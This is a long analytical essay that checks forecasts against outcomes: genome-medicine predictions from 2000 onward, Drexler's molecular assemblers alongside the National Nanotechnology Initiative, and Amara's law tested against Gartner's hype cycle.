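President Clinton, who hosted the announcement, said that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases", according to the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via satellite)* (2000). He suggested that his listeners' grandchildren might know cancer "only as a constellation of stars". Craig Venter, the head of Celera, saw "at least the potential to reduce the number of cancer deaths to zero" within the lifetimes of those present. Cancer still kills more than 600,000 Americans a year, but neither man gave a specific date.

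When a reporter asked after the ceremony, Collins predicted that within 10 years people would be able to learn their genetic risk of common illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease. He added that "perhaps in another 15 or 20 years" there would be "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" (*White House Press Briefing*, 2000). Venter warned that progress on the diseases people cared about most could take longer.

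Critics later complained that the genome had failed to produce cures within a decade, but Scientific American's *Where's my genome sequence?* pointed out that nobody at the event had promised that. Collins had set a deadline of 2020 for new treatments.

Collins had described what he expected in more detail in his 1999 lecture, using an imaginary patient. John, a 23-year-old with high cholesterol, visits his doctor in 2010 and takes 15 genetic tests. They show that he has 2.5 times the usual risk of heart disease, 4 times the risk of colon cancer and 6 times the risk of lung cancer. Each result depends on only one or two genes, some of which Collins had made up. John gets a drug chosen to suit his genes and is frightened into giving up smoking. The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention, part of the US public health agency, replied that there was little investment in the studies needed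 to make such a visit possible.

### Scoring the forecasts for 2010 and 2020

Around 2000 Collins also drew up lists of what genetics would achieve in each coming decade. He reprinted the 2010 list in *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010) and showed the lists for 2010, 2020 and 2030 on slides for a talk, *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 2010).

| Forecast | Due | Result |
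|---|---|---|
| Predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions | 2010 | Kept, but most tests for common diseases predicted little |
| Ways to reduce the risk for several of these | 2010 | Kept |
| Many primary-care doctors begin to practise genetic medicine | 2010 | Doubtful |
| Genetic testing of embryos widely available and fiercely debated | 2010 | Kept |
| US ban on genetic discrimination | 2010 | Kept in 2008, for jobs and health insurance |
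| Unequal access to genetic medicine | 2010 | Kept |
| Gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure and other conditions | 2020 | Mostly missed |
| Cancer treatment matched to each tumour's mutations | 2020 | Partly kept |
| Genetic tests to guide prescribing standard for many drugs | 2020 | Missed |
| Diagnosis of mental illness transformed | 2020 | Missed |
| Signs that editing inheritable DNA could be safe | 2020 | Missed |

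Collins judged that all six forecasts for 2010 had come true, with caveats. His judgment was generous on the forecast about primary-care doctors. When the biotechnology magazine GEN asked experts to assess some of his forecasts in 2021, the genetic counsellor Laura Hercher said that doctors still weren't comfortable interpreting genetic results. Some surgeons were removing both breasts from women whose tests had found only a variant of unknown significance.

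The other five forecasts for 2010 did come true, but they were much easier than the ones for 2020. Tests for inherited breast and colon cancer already existed in 2000, and unequal access was a safe prediction. All six could have come true without anyone living longer. The forecasts for 2020 mostly required new treatments or big changes in what doctors did, and none came fully true. Those Collins made in 2000 that remain unmet have a delay ratio of at least 1.3.

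The prediction about cancer came closest to coming true. An oncologist told GEN that doctors routinely use mutations to choose drugs for several cancers, but Collins had expected them to analyse every tumour this way. Testing patients' genes before prescribing "remains relatively rare", according to a pharmacist who runs one of the few programmes that do it. Psychiatrists still diagnose mental illness from symptoms. The most important new diabetes drugs of the period, such as semaglutide, came from research on gut hormones rather than the genome. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited the DNA of twin girls as embryos. Scientists widely condemned him, and an international commission concluded in 2020 that inheritable editing was not yet safe enough to use.

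The score depends on which version of these lists is used. GEN credits Collins with predicting a $1,000 genome by 2030. The sequencing company Illumina claimed to have reached that price in 2014, which would give a ratio of 0.5. But in Global Agenda (2003), Collins called the $1,000 genome a goal for the next ten years, which gives a ratio of 1.1.

The remaining forecasts aren't due yet, but Collins's forecast that average lifespan would reach 90 by 2030 is already very unlikely to come true. American life expectancy has risen from about 77 in 2000 to about 79.

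Drell and Adamson (2000), also government scientists, were further off. They predicted that by 2020 there would be at least six times as many drugs as the 500 they counted in 2000, and that gene therapy could cure several hundred diseases. Their forecast required at least 2,500 new drugs, but the main drug division of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved about 640 in those two decades. By the end of 2020 the agency had approved two gene therapies for inherited diseases. Yet Drell and Adamson underestimated how fast sequencing would advance. They expected scientists to have sequenced only about 1,000 organisms by 2020, and the actual number was many times higher.

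### The verdicts of 2010 and 2020

Ten years after the White House event, Collins conceded that the project "has not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". Venter told *Der Spiegel* that the medical benefits so far were close to zero. Collins blamed others for the disappointment, telling Reuters that many early predictions had been prematurely hyped (*Ten years on, genomic revolution only just starting*, 2010).

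He also moved his deadline from 2020 to as late as 2030. In 2000 he expected treatment to be transformed within 20 years. A decade later, he said in HealthDay's *Human genome turns 10* that most of the revolution lay "in the next 10 to 20 years".

Shortly before the original deadline, Paneth and the physiologist Michael Joyner (2019) observed that the complete transformation had not occurred. In 2021, by contrast, GEN called Collins's predictions fairly accurate overall. But several of its experts ran or had founded companies in the fields they were judging. For example, the head of a gene therapy company said that a world without genetic disease "feels within reach".

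### Thousands of small effects

Geneticists had built their reputation on diseases such as cystic fibrosis, which are caused by a fault in a single gene. A researcher who finds that gene can build a reliable test and knows what a treatment has to fix. Common diseases are polygenic, meaning many genes each change a person's risk slightly, and diet, smoking and chance also matter.

Collins and his colleagues knew in 2000 that several genes contribute to diabetes, but they underestimated the number, reporting that researchers expected five to ten, and perhaps more. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) reports that two recent studies raised the number of genes linked to type 2 diabetes from 217 to 862. Scientists also didn't know how many genes humans have. In a 1999 lecture, Collins put the total at about 80,000, but the real figure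 is about 20,000.

Researchers find these small effects with a genome-wide association study, which compares DNA from many people with a disease and many without it. At each of perhaps a million places where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter, they check whether one version is more frequent among the patients. A million tests at the usual standard of 1 in 20 would produce about 50,000 false positives, so researchers accept a result only if chance would produce it less than 5 times in 100 million, the threshold that *Genetics and educational attainment* describes.

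Such a strict threshold requires huge samples. Suppose that at some place in the genome, 32 percent of the copies in patients have a particular letter, compared with 30 percent in healthy people, which corresponds to roughly 10 percent higher odds of disease. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance. The study would need about 16,000 in each group for an even chance of detecting it, and four times as many if the difference were half as large. Researchers also learn only roughly where in the genome to look. People inherit neighbouring letters together, and most of the letters these studies find lie outside genes, so it can take years to work out which gene is responsible.

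According to *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, a study of 5.4 million people found 12,111 variants associated with height, which together explain about 40 percent of the differences in height among people of European ancestry. *Mapping the Genetic Landscape of Psychiatric Disorders With the MiXeR Toolset* gives estimates for other traits that range from a few dozen variants for some substances in the blood to nearly 20,000 for post-traumatic stress disorder.

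John's tests could not have worked by checking only one or two genes per disease. Researchers can now add up the effects of a person's variants across the whole genome to produce a risk score. One such score, published in 2018, identified the 8 percent of people with at least three times the usual risk of heart disease. These scores are close to what Collins imagined, but few doctors use them.

### Missing heritability

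Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait across a population that is due to genetic differences. Researchers have traditionally estimated it by comparing how alike identical twins are with how alike fraternal twins are. By 2010 they were worried because the variants they had found explained only a small fraction of heritability, and they called the rest "missing heritability". Collins expected much of it to turn up as sequencing improved, and thought prediction would get better within about five years.

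Part of the gap came from variants whose effects were too small to pass the strict threshold. Statisticians can estimate the combined effect of all common variants without identifying each one, and these estimates accounted for much of the gap. Rare variants, which the early studies did not measure, were another suspected cause.

In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with the complete genomes of 347,630 people in Britain. Across 34 traits and diseases, the genomes accounted on average for about 88 percent of the heritability estimated from relatives in the same population. Common variants contributed 68 percentage points and rare variants contributed 20.

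Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* reports that both sides of the old debate consider it settled but disagree about who won. The genomes account for nearly all the heritability seen among ordinary relatives. In Wainschtein and colleagues' data, genes explain about 28 percent of the differences between people on average, whereas twin studies usually give 50 to 60 percent. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* argues that the twin estimates were too high because relatives share environments as well as genes. Two other methods, which compare people within families, also give about 30 percent. The argument about twin studies is probably right for most physical traits. The question is still open for education and intelligence, because the estimates change a lot when corrected for where people live.

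Either way, a trait's heritability limits how well any genetic test can predict it. Heritability estimated from complete genomes is 71 percent for height but only 23 percent for chronic heart disease. Even a perfect reading of John's DNA would have left most of his heart disease risk unexplained.

### Cheap genomes and expensive drugs

Collins estimates in *A genome story* that the first human genome cost about $400 million to sequence. By 2001 a laboratory could have sequenced another for about $100 million. The price was $9,500 in 2010 and is now a few hundred dollars or less, a drop that few products have matched in size and speed.

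Finding genes sped up accordingly. In the 1980s, Collins and about 100 other researchers took ten years to find the cystic fibrosis gene, which he estimates cost $50 million. By 2010, he wrote, a good graduate student could do it in a few days. But the first drug to correct the effects of a faulty cystic fibrosis gene reached patients 23 years after the discovery, in 2012. Even if the search had taken no time, the whole process would have taken 23 years instead of 33, making it only 1.4 times as fast.

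Developing drugs, meanwhile, had been getting more expensive for decades. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips. The decline continued even as chemists learned to make and test molecules hundreds of times faster and biologists learned to read genomes.

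They proposed four main causes. The first, which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem, is that a new drug has to compete with all the good older ones, many of which are now cheap. A songwriter would have the same difficulty if people never tired of Beatles records and could get them for free. Another is that regulators tighten the rules after each safety scandal and rarely loosen them. Drug companies also tended to spend more on research and hire more people, whether or not this produced more drugs.

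The remaining cause is the one most closely related to the genome. Companies used to test a modest number of chemicals on animals or patients to see what effects they had. Later they chose a single protein that they believed was involved in a disease and tested huge numbers of chemicals against it. This is much faster, but the resulting drug won't work if the protein turns out not to matter in patients. The genome gave companies thousands of new proteins to try but, at first, little help in choosing among them. Scannell and colleagues didn't measure how much each cause contributed, so their list offers only plausible explanations.

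The decline stopped around 2010. The FDA's main drug division approved an average of 23 new drugs a year from 2001 to 2010 and 41 a year from 2011 to 2020, and Scannell and others reported in 2020 that output per dollar had begun to recover. They credited better evidence for choosing targets, including genetic evidence, and a shift towards rare diseases, for which trials are smaller and there are fewer existing drugs to improve on. But the recovery has not come close to reversing a roughly eightyfold fall. A drug still typically takes 10 to 15 years and more than $2 billion to develop, according to *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, and about half of failures happen because the drug doesn't work well enough.

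### Choosing better targets

The best evidence that the genome is helping drug development comes from comparing drugs with and without genetic support. A drug has genetic support if variants in the gene for its target protein are linked to the disease it is meant to treat, or to a very similar one. Minikel and colleagues matched 29,476 pairs of drug targets and diseases with 81,939 links between genes and traits. Drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from a first human trial to the market, and 3.7 times as likely when the support came from genes that cause single-gene diseases.

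Only about 10 percent of drugs that enter human trials win approval. If genetic support multiplies a drug's chance of success by 2.6, about one in four supported drugs would succeed, compared with one in eleven of the others. That would be a large saving, although about three quarters of the supported drugs would still fail.

Surprisingly, variants with tiny effects were as useful for finding drugs as those with larger ones. A common variant near the gene for the protein that statins block changes cholesterol only slightly, but statins lower it a lot because a drug can block a protein far more strongly than the variant alters it. The small effects of individual variants in polygenic disease are therefore a bigger obstacle to predicting who will fall ill than to finding drugs.

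In most cases in this comparison, however, researchers discovered the genetic link after the company had chosen its target. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions, about earlier studies of this kind, that it remains unclear how much companies would gain by using genetics to choose targets from the start. Companies still rarely do so. When Minikel and colleagues did their study, only 4.8 percent of the pairs in human trials had genetic support, about the same share as among pairs that companies had abandoned.

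Counting only drugs that began with a genetic discovery gives a much smaller number. *Twenty years of genome-wide association studies* cites a 2023 review that found 40 of them, 36 for rare diseases and 4 for common ones.

### From gene to patient

Drugs that begin with a genetic discovery take 21 years on average to win approval, according to earlier research cited by Minikel and colleagues. At that pace, genes found in the first years after the draft sequence should be leading to approved drugs about now.

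| Disease | Genetic discovery | First approved treatment based on it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cystic fibrosis | 1989 | Ivacaftor, 2012 | 23 |
| Spinal muscular atrophy | 1995 | Nusinersen, 2016 | 21 |
| Inherited blindness (RPE65 gene) | 1997 | Luxturna, 2017 | 20 |
| High cholesterol (PCSK9 gene) | 2003 | Alirocumab and evolocumab, 2015 | 12 |
| Sickle-cell disease (BCL11A gene) | 2007 | Casgevy, 2023 | 16 |

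Even these dates make progress on cystic fibrosis look faster than it was for most patients. Ivacaftor at first helped only about 4 percent of them, those with particular mutations. A drug combination that works for about 90 percent arrived in 2019, thirty years after the gene was discovered.

The PCSK9 drugs were the fastest because natural mutations had already shown what blocking the protein would do. In 2003 researchers found French families with an overactive PCSK9 gene and high rates of heart disease. Others then found that about 2 percent of African Americans in a Dallas study had a version that didn't work and much lower cholesterol, as *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome* recounts. Since these people were healthy, blocking the protein was likely to lower cholesterol safely. The drugs worked, but they cost about $14,000 a year at launch, and most patients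 stayed on cheap statins.

Gene therapy supplies a working copy of a faulty gene, usually inside a harmless virus. In 2000, Collins and his colleagues wrote that the field had already had a series of disappointments. Luxturna, the first gene therapy approved in the United States for an inherited disease, improves sight in people with one rare form of blindness. In 2019 the FDA approved Zolgensma, a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy that cost $2.1 million per patient. The worst form of the disease kills most patients before the age of two.

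A treatment for sickle-cell disease came by a different route. Scientists had known the cause since the 1950s, a single changed letter in a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. But babies are born with another form of haemoglobin that works well, and the body switches it off after birth. Genome-wide association studies in 2007 and 2008 pointed to the gene BCL11A as the switch. The treatment, Casgevy, disables this switch in a patient's own blood stem cells using CRISPR, a tool introduced in 2012 for cutting DNA at a chosen place. British regulators approved it in November 2023 and the FDA a month later. Patients first need chemotherapy to clear their bone marrow, and the American list price is $2.2 million, so few of the millions of people with the disease are likely to get it soon.

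The fastest case so far is a treatment designed for one baby, KJ Muldoon. He was born near Philadelphia in August 2024 with a mutation that stopped his liver from clearing ammonia from his blood, a condition that kills about half of affected babies. His doctors and their collaborators designed a gene editor to correct the single wrong letter in his DNA, tested it in cells and animals, and gave him the first dose in February 2025, about six months after his diagnosis. He was soon able to eat more protein and take less medicine, though his doctors didn't call it a cure. They could move so quickly because they knew the exact cause, could use a delivery method others had already developed, and didn't need to run a trial on thousands of people.

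In 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on approving such individual treatments based on evidence from very few patients. Thousands of rare diseases have a single known genetic cause, and many could in principle be treated this way. The approach offers much less to people with type 2 diabetes, who have no single mutation to correct.

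## Nanotechnology, 1986 to 2026

The engineer Eric Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous in 1986 as a name for machines that would build objects molecule by molecule. By January 2000, when President Clinton announced a research programme in nanotechnology, people also used the word for other engineering of matter at a scale of billionths of a metre. Most of the scientists the programme funded were developing tiny particles, thin coatings and new materials. Those materials are now in vaccines and televisions, but nobody has built Drexler's machines.

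### How an assembler would work

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described a machine he called an assembler. Its main part would be a robot arm about fifty million times shorter than a human one. A device behind the arm would read instructions from a tape, and conveyors would bring molecules for fuel and building material. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle quote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the arm moves each piece into place and a chemical reaction bonds it there.

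Chemists normally mix huge numbers of molecules, which collide at random and react wherever they can. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to one chosen spot, a method that Drexler called mechanosynthesis. He had some reason to think this possible, because living cells contain ribosomes, which build proteins one unit at a time from genetic instructions.

Small arms can move very fast, and Drexler pointed out that a fast enzyme already processes almost a million molecules a second. But even at a million atoms a second, one assembler would need 19 billion years to put together 12 grams of carbon. Assemblers would therefore have to build more assemblers. If each contained a billion atoms, it could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, and the number after $t$ seconds would be

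$$N = 2^{t/1000}$$

After ten hours there would be 68 billion of them. After a little over 13 hours there would be enough to make the 12 grams in an hour.

### What Drexler expected, and when

*Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* (Drexler, 1985), a talk on life extension, described machines that would repair the body's cells and let people "live indefinitely in perfect health". Drexler's book also described clean factories that could make almost anything, and the settlement of the solar system. Assemblers would be useful because they could double their numbers by copying themselves, but he warned in the book that they would threaten life on Earth if they escaped and kept doing so.

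Drexler was careful about dates. The roboticist Hans Moravec, reviewing the book, said that Drexler expected all this in under fifty years, which would make the deadline 2036. When Drexler and two co-authors took up the question in 1991, they answered "No one knows" (Ventura, 2026, *Engines of Creation at 40*). In 2005 the futurist Ray Kurzweil named 2025 as the most likely year for advanced nanotechnology to arrive, and expected factories to be using it widely by the late 2020s. That year passed without it, so his delay ratio is already slightly above 1. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, concedes that nobody is close to a working device and wonders whether it will always seem about 20 years away.

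Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2015) that *Engines of Creation* used a looser standard of proof than *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book. *Nanosystems* describes desktop factories with fixed machinery instead of free-roaming assemblers.

### The argument with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, became interested in nanotechnology after reading Drexler's book. In September 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. The two men then exchanged letters, which Baum introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003).

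Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that an assembler wouldn't have room for all the fingers it needed. When an atom forms a bond, the atoms around it move too, so he thought each one would need a finger to control it, and fingers are also made of atoms. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom might bond to the finger holding it, so that the arm couldn't release it.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position a whole molecule, and most of its atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. In one reaction he had designed, the arm lets go by twisting 90 degrees to break one bond and then pulling to break another.

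Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry without fingers. But he said enzymes work only in water and can't make silicon, steel or copper. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without them. He argued that a machine that kept molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. He said engineers could choose a different combination of molecules if one still gave the wrong product.

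In his last letter, Smalley said pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually not the desired one. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short". He also accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-copying robots.

Drexler won the argument about fingers because Smalley attacked a design Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley was also wrong that enzymes work only in water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some work in other liquids. His objection that the reactions would be unreliable was much stronger, and Drexler could answer it only with calculations. But Smalley went too far when he treated the lack of a working method as evidence that none could exist.

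Congress considered the independent review Drexler had asked for, but the law that President Bush signed in December 2003 called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules join up without a machine to place them. A spokesman for the nanotechnology industry, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, said that neither scientists nor Congress wanted to play with Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions". The resulting review, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), did consider the factories Drexler had proposed. It concluded that nobody could yet predict how fast or accurate they would be, and recommended funding experiments.

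Most chemists who build molecular machines still work in liquids, as Smalley thought they would have to. Three of them won the Nobel Prize in 2016. The following year, David Leigh's group in Manchester reported a molecule with an arm that moves another molecule between two sites. Chemists can program it to make any one of four products. This is a very limited form of programmable construction, far from the dry factories described in *Nanosystems*.

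### Placing atoms in 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has tested Smalley's objection directly. Its research team includes Freitas and Merkle, who have worked on Drexler's ideas for decades. The team's first paper, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025), described pulling single hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) then described adding carbon.

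The researchers worked in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero. Molecules standing upright on one surface served as tools, each carrying a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The researchers first removed two hydrogen atoms from a silicon chip above, leaving two silicon atoms ready to bond. They then stripped the iodine from a tool and brought the tool and chip together in tiny steps until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the two apart, the carbon usually stayed on the chip. They did this nine times, with a new tool each time, to draw an X from 18 carbon atoms. They could also add a second pair on top of the first to make a chain of four.

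Across four versions of the procedure, 327 of 351 attempts (93 percent) gave the intended result. So, at least for this reaction, Smalley was wrong that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong one. The list of demonstrated reactions is still short, though *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) extended it to removing silicon atoms as well as adding material.

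Reliability is also far below what an assembler needs. At 93 percent per step, nine steps in a row would all succeed about half the time. To have the same chance of placing a billion atoms without an error, a machine would need an error rate about a hundred million times lower. It could tolerate a higher rate if it found and repaired its mistakes, but checking and repair would add steps. Drexler expected about a million reactions a second, whereas Cowie and colleagues stopped to take a picture after every approach.

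Other laboratories are automating simpler work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee moves individual molecules into patterns. It does this faster than a person steering each one, but arranging molecules on a surface is easier than bonding them into a solid object.

Atomic Machines, an American company, has raised $250 million for a "Matter Compiler" that makes tiny machines from computer code (Popa, 2026, *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch*). The names of the company and its technology both suggest an assembler, but the products are micro-machines, with parts thousands of times larger than an atom. They may well be useful, but their success would not be evidence that Drexler was right.

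### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

Clinton announced the American programme at the California Institute of Technology on 21 January 2000. The White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) promised 84 percent more money for the field and called it the way to "the next industrial revolution". In his prepared speech, *Remarks on Science and Technology Investments* (2000), Clinton gave three examples of its goals: materials with ten times the strength of steel at a fraction of the weight, a device the size of a sugar cube that held the contents of the Library of Congress, and tests that could find a tumour of only a few cells. He said some of these goals "may take 20 or more years".

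That was a sensible caution, and almost 27 years later the results are mixed. Individual carbon nanotubes, rolled-up sheets of carbon one atom thick, can be more than ten times as strong as steel. Fibres spun from them are much weaker because neighbouring tubes slide past one another. Six 2-terabyte memory cards fit in about a cubic centimetre, enough for the library's printed text, usually estimated at 10 terabytes, but not for its films and recordings. Doctors still can't reliably find a tumour of only a few cells.

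Clinton also quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's question about arranging atoms one by one, which Drexler regarded as the origin of his ideas. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians believed they were investing in Drexler's vision rather than in products such as stain-resistant trousers. It's hard to know what most politicians believed, but Clinton's speech could easily have given them that impression. The programme's scientists thus benefited from Drexler's vision, though many of them rejected it.

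### The trillion-dollar market

In 2000 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, estimated that products in which nanotechnology played a key role would be worth $1 trillion a year by 2015. It expected the work to require about 2 million people. The consultancy Cientifica later reported the workforce estimate as 200 million, in a passage reproduced in Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* (2007).

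The dollar figure depended on counting the full price of products that contained nanomaterial. Nanowerk cites Cientifica's own example of a $100 dose of a drug, which counted as $100 towards the market although it contained only 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial. Another firm, Lux Research, would have counted the entire price of a Chevrolet Impala because one component contained nanoparticles.

| What the total includes | Year | Worldwide sales |
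|---|---|---|
| Raw nanomaterials | 2005 | $0.4 billion |
| New nanotechnologies and products using them | 2004 | Under $13 billion |
| The same, plus established materials and processes | 2004 | $158 billion |
| All products containing nanotechnology | 2013 | Over $1,000 billion |

The first three figures come from Lux. The National Research Council noted that 92 percent of the $158 billion came from already established materials and processes.

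Mihail Roco, who led nanotechnology policy at the National Science Foundation, said that his trillion-dollar forecast included all computer chips, half of all medicines and half of all chemical catalysts (Water & Wastes Digest's *Nanotechnology may aid environment*). In 2013 the world bought about $306 billion of chips and nearly $1 trillion of medicines. All of the chips and half of the medicines come to about $800 billion, so the forecast was attainable even if nanotechnology created no new industry.

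According to Lab Manager's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available*, a survey partly funded by the foundation found that sales passed $1 trillion in 2013, which gives a delay ratio of 0.9. The survey's total had more than doubled in the two years to 2012, probably partly because existing products newly met the definition. If the forecast had been about raw nanomaterials, it would still be unmet, with a ratio of at least 1.7. Roco's forecast was about finished products, so it's fair to say he was right, but their sales were a poor measure of how much nanotechnology had added to the economy.

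Some forecasts were too high even with this generous method. Lux expected about $1.5 trillion by 2010, more than four times the survey's figure of $339 billion for that year.

### What the materials achieved

The most important result so far is the lipid nanoparticle, a ball of fatty molecules about 100 nanometres across. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines use it to carry messenger RNA, which holds the instructions for making a protein. The body quickly destroys unprotected RNA. A cell takes the particle into an acidic compartment, where the acid gives some of the fatty molecules a positive charge. This helps them break through the compartment's wall and release the RNA. Without such a carrier, the vaccines would have worked much less well, however fast scientists had designed them. The gene editor that KJ Muldoon received in 2025 reached his liver in the same kind of particle.

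Clinton's programme does not deserve all the credit for this. Researchers had been putting drugs inside fatty particles since the 1970s, and much of the work on the modern version took place in Canada. In 2018, American regulators approved the first drug to use it.

Quantum dots have a similar history. They are semiconductor crystals a few nanometres wide, and smaller ones give off bluer light because they confine their electrons more tightly. Manufacturers use them to improve the colours of television screens. Scientists discovered them in the early 1980s, before Drexler's book, and three of the pioneers won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2023.

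Most other nanotechnology products are less dramatic. More than 90 percent of those released over about a decade contained one or more of six base materials, according to Tech Design Forums' *The fundamental question*. The six include titanium dioxide and zinc oxide, which block ultraviolet light in sunscreen, and silver, which kills bacteria on coated fabrics. They also include carbon nanotubes, which Smalley studied. Nanotubes are mainly used to help battery electrodes conduct electricity, and their annual sales are probably no more than a few billion dollars.

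Chipmaking is by far the largest industry on the list, but chipmakers had been shrinking the features on their chips since the 1960s and would have got them below 100 nanometres without a nanotechnology programme. The chips' labels are also misleading, since the closest wires on a "3-nanometre" chip are more than 20 nanometres apart.

### Changing what the name covers

StatNano's *A Big Bet on Nanotechnology Has Paid off* (2021) says that the American programme "promised a lot" and "has delivered more". This is defensible if nanotechnology means useful materials and devices at the nanometre scale, but false if it means what Drexler meant, because no one has built a working assembler. Since the word has both meanings, someone who promised "nanotechnology" in 1986 could cite a vaccine today as a success.

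By 2003, Drexler was calling his goal "molecular manufacturing" because so many people were using "nanotechnology" for other things. The new name made his promise easier to check and made it harder for him to count products such as sunscreen as fulfilling it. Judging a promise as its author wrote it requires keeping the original meaning of its words. This is easier when the promise describes a specific thing rather than a field, because anyone can tell whether a machine has built a copy of itself, while people disagree about what counts as nanotechnology.

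## Amara's law and the hype cycle, tested against data

When a technology is late, its backers often argue that new technologies always disappoint at first and end up doing more than anyone expected. Supporters of Drexler's assemblers can make this argument, and so can investors in small reactors or robotaxis. It is known as Amara's law, after Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation. He said that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The research firm Gartner charts a similar pattern in its hype cycle, in which expectations of a technology peak, collapse and then recover as people adopt it.

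If both ideas were reliable, a slump would be a normal stage on the way to success. The hype cycle is easier to check, because Gartner has published its charts since 1995. Most of the technologies on those charts don't follow the cycle.

### Where the law comes from

Nobody seems to have recorded when Amara first stated his law. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates it to 1978 but names no book or article. Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* reports that Amara's colleagues suggest he said it in the 1960s or 1970s. In Boing Boing's obituary, *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), a colleague at the institute quoted it as his.

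The idea is older than 1978. In 1965 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. Bill Gates made the same point about two years and ten years in a 1996 edition of his book *The Road Ahead*, according to the quotation site WIST (2023).

Licklider and Gates gave numbers of years, but Amara didn't. His version is much harder to prove wrong because someone defending it can always choose where the short run ends. Solar power, for example, looked overestimated in 1990 and underestimated by 2016.

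The law also makes two separate claims, that forecasts for the next few years are usually too high and that forecasts for a distant date are usually too low. Testing the second claim requires an early forecast for a distant date. Showing that the technology became important isn't enough, because people may have expected it to become even more important. Nuclear power, for example, became important but fell far short of the forecasts of the 1970s.

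Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), an economics column, offers a reason for each half of the law. Early forecasts are too high because engineers overlook the dull obstacles outside the laboratory, such as purchasing rules, training and staff who like their routines. For example, VideaHealth sold dentists software that finds cavities in X-rays. Dentists didn't mind the help, but a coloured overlay won them over because they could show it to patients, who often leave without having a cavity filled. The company could only learn this by watching dentists use the product.

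Long-run forecasts are too low, on this account, because thousands of firms solve such problems separately and then build on one another's solutions. In the 1990s, MP3 files made it possible to send music over the internet, but there were no licences or payment systems for them, and the record industry's revenues fell. Over the next two decades companies added legal downloads, smartphones and subscriptions, and streaming changed how people make, sell and find music. This is a good explanation of how the law could be true. But music is an example that ended well, and the first half of the story could also describe a technology that never recovered.

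### Gartner's curve

In 1992 Howard Fosdick pointed out in a trade magazine that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's computer department. David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, says that Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted Fosdick's graph in 1995. Linden and Fenn (2003) describe five stages in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*.

| Stage | What happens | Share of likely users who have adopted |
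|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, but there is usually nothing to buy | None |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Press coverage is at its height, and the first products are expensive and hard to use | Almost none |
| Trough of disillusionment | Early trials fail in public and some suppliers close or merge | Under 5 percent |
| Slope of enlightenment | Suppliers improve their products and users learn what they are good for | From under 5 to about 30 percent |
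| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream customers buy | About 30 percent and rising |

In the 2003 version of Gartner's hype cycle, the horizontal axis shows a technology's maturity and the vertical axis shows its visibility. An adoption curve, the older tool, shows the share of potential users who have adopted the technology. It is usually S-shaped, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Nearly all of the hype curve's rise and fall happens before the adoption curve begins to climb. For example, if 1,000 hospitals could use a new scanner and three have bought one, adoption is close to zero, but the hype curve may be at its peak.

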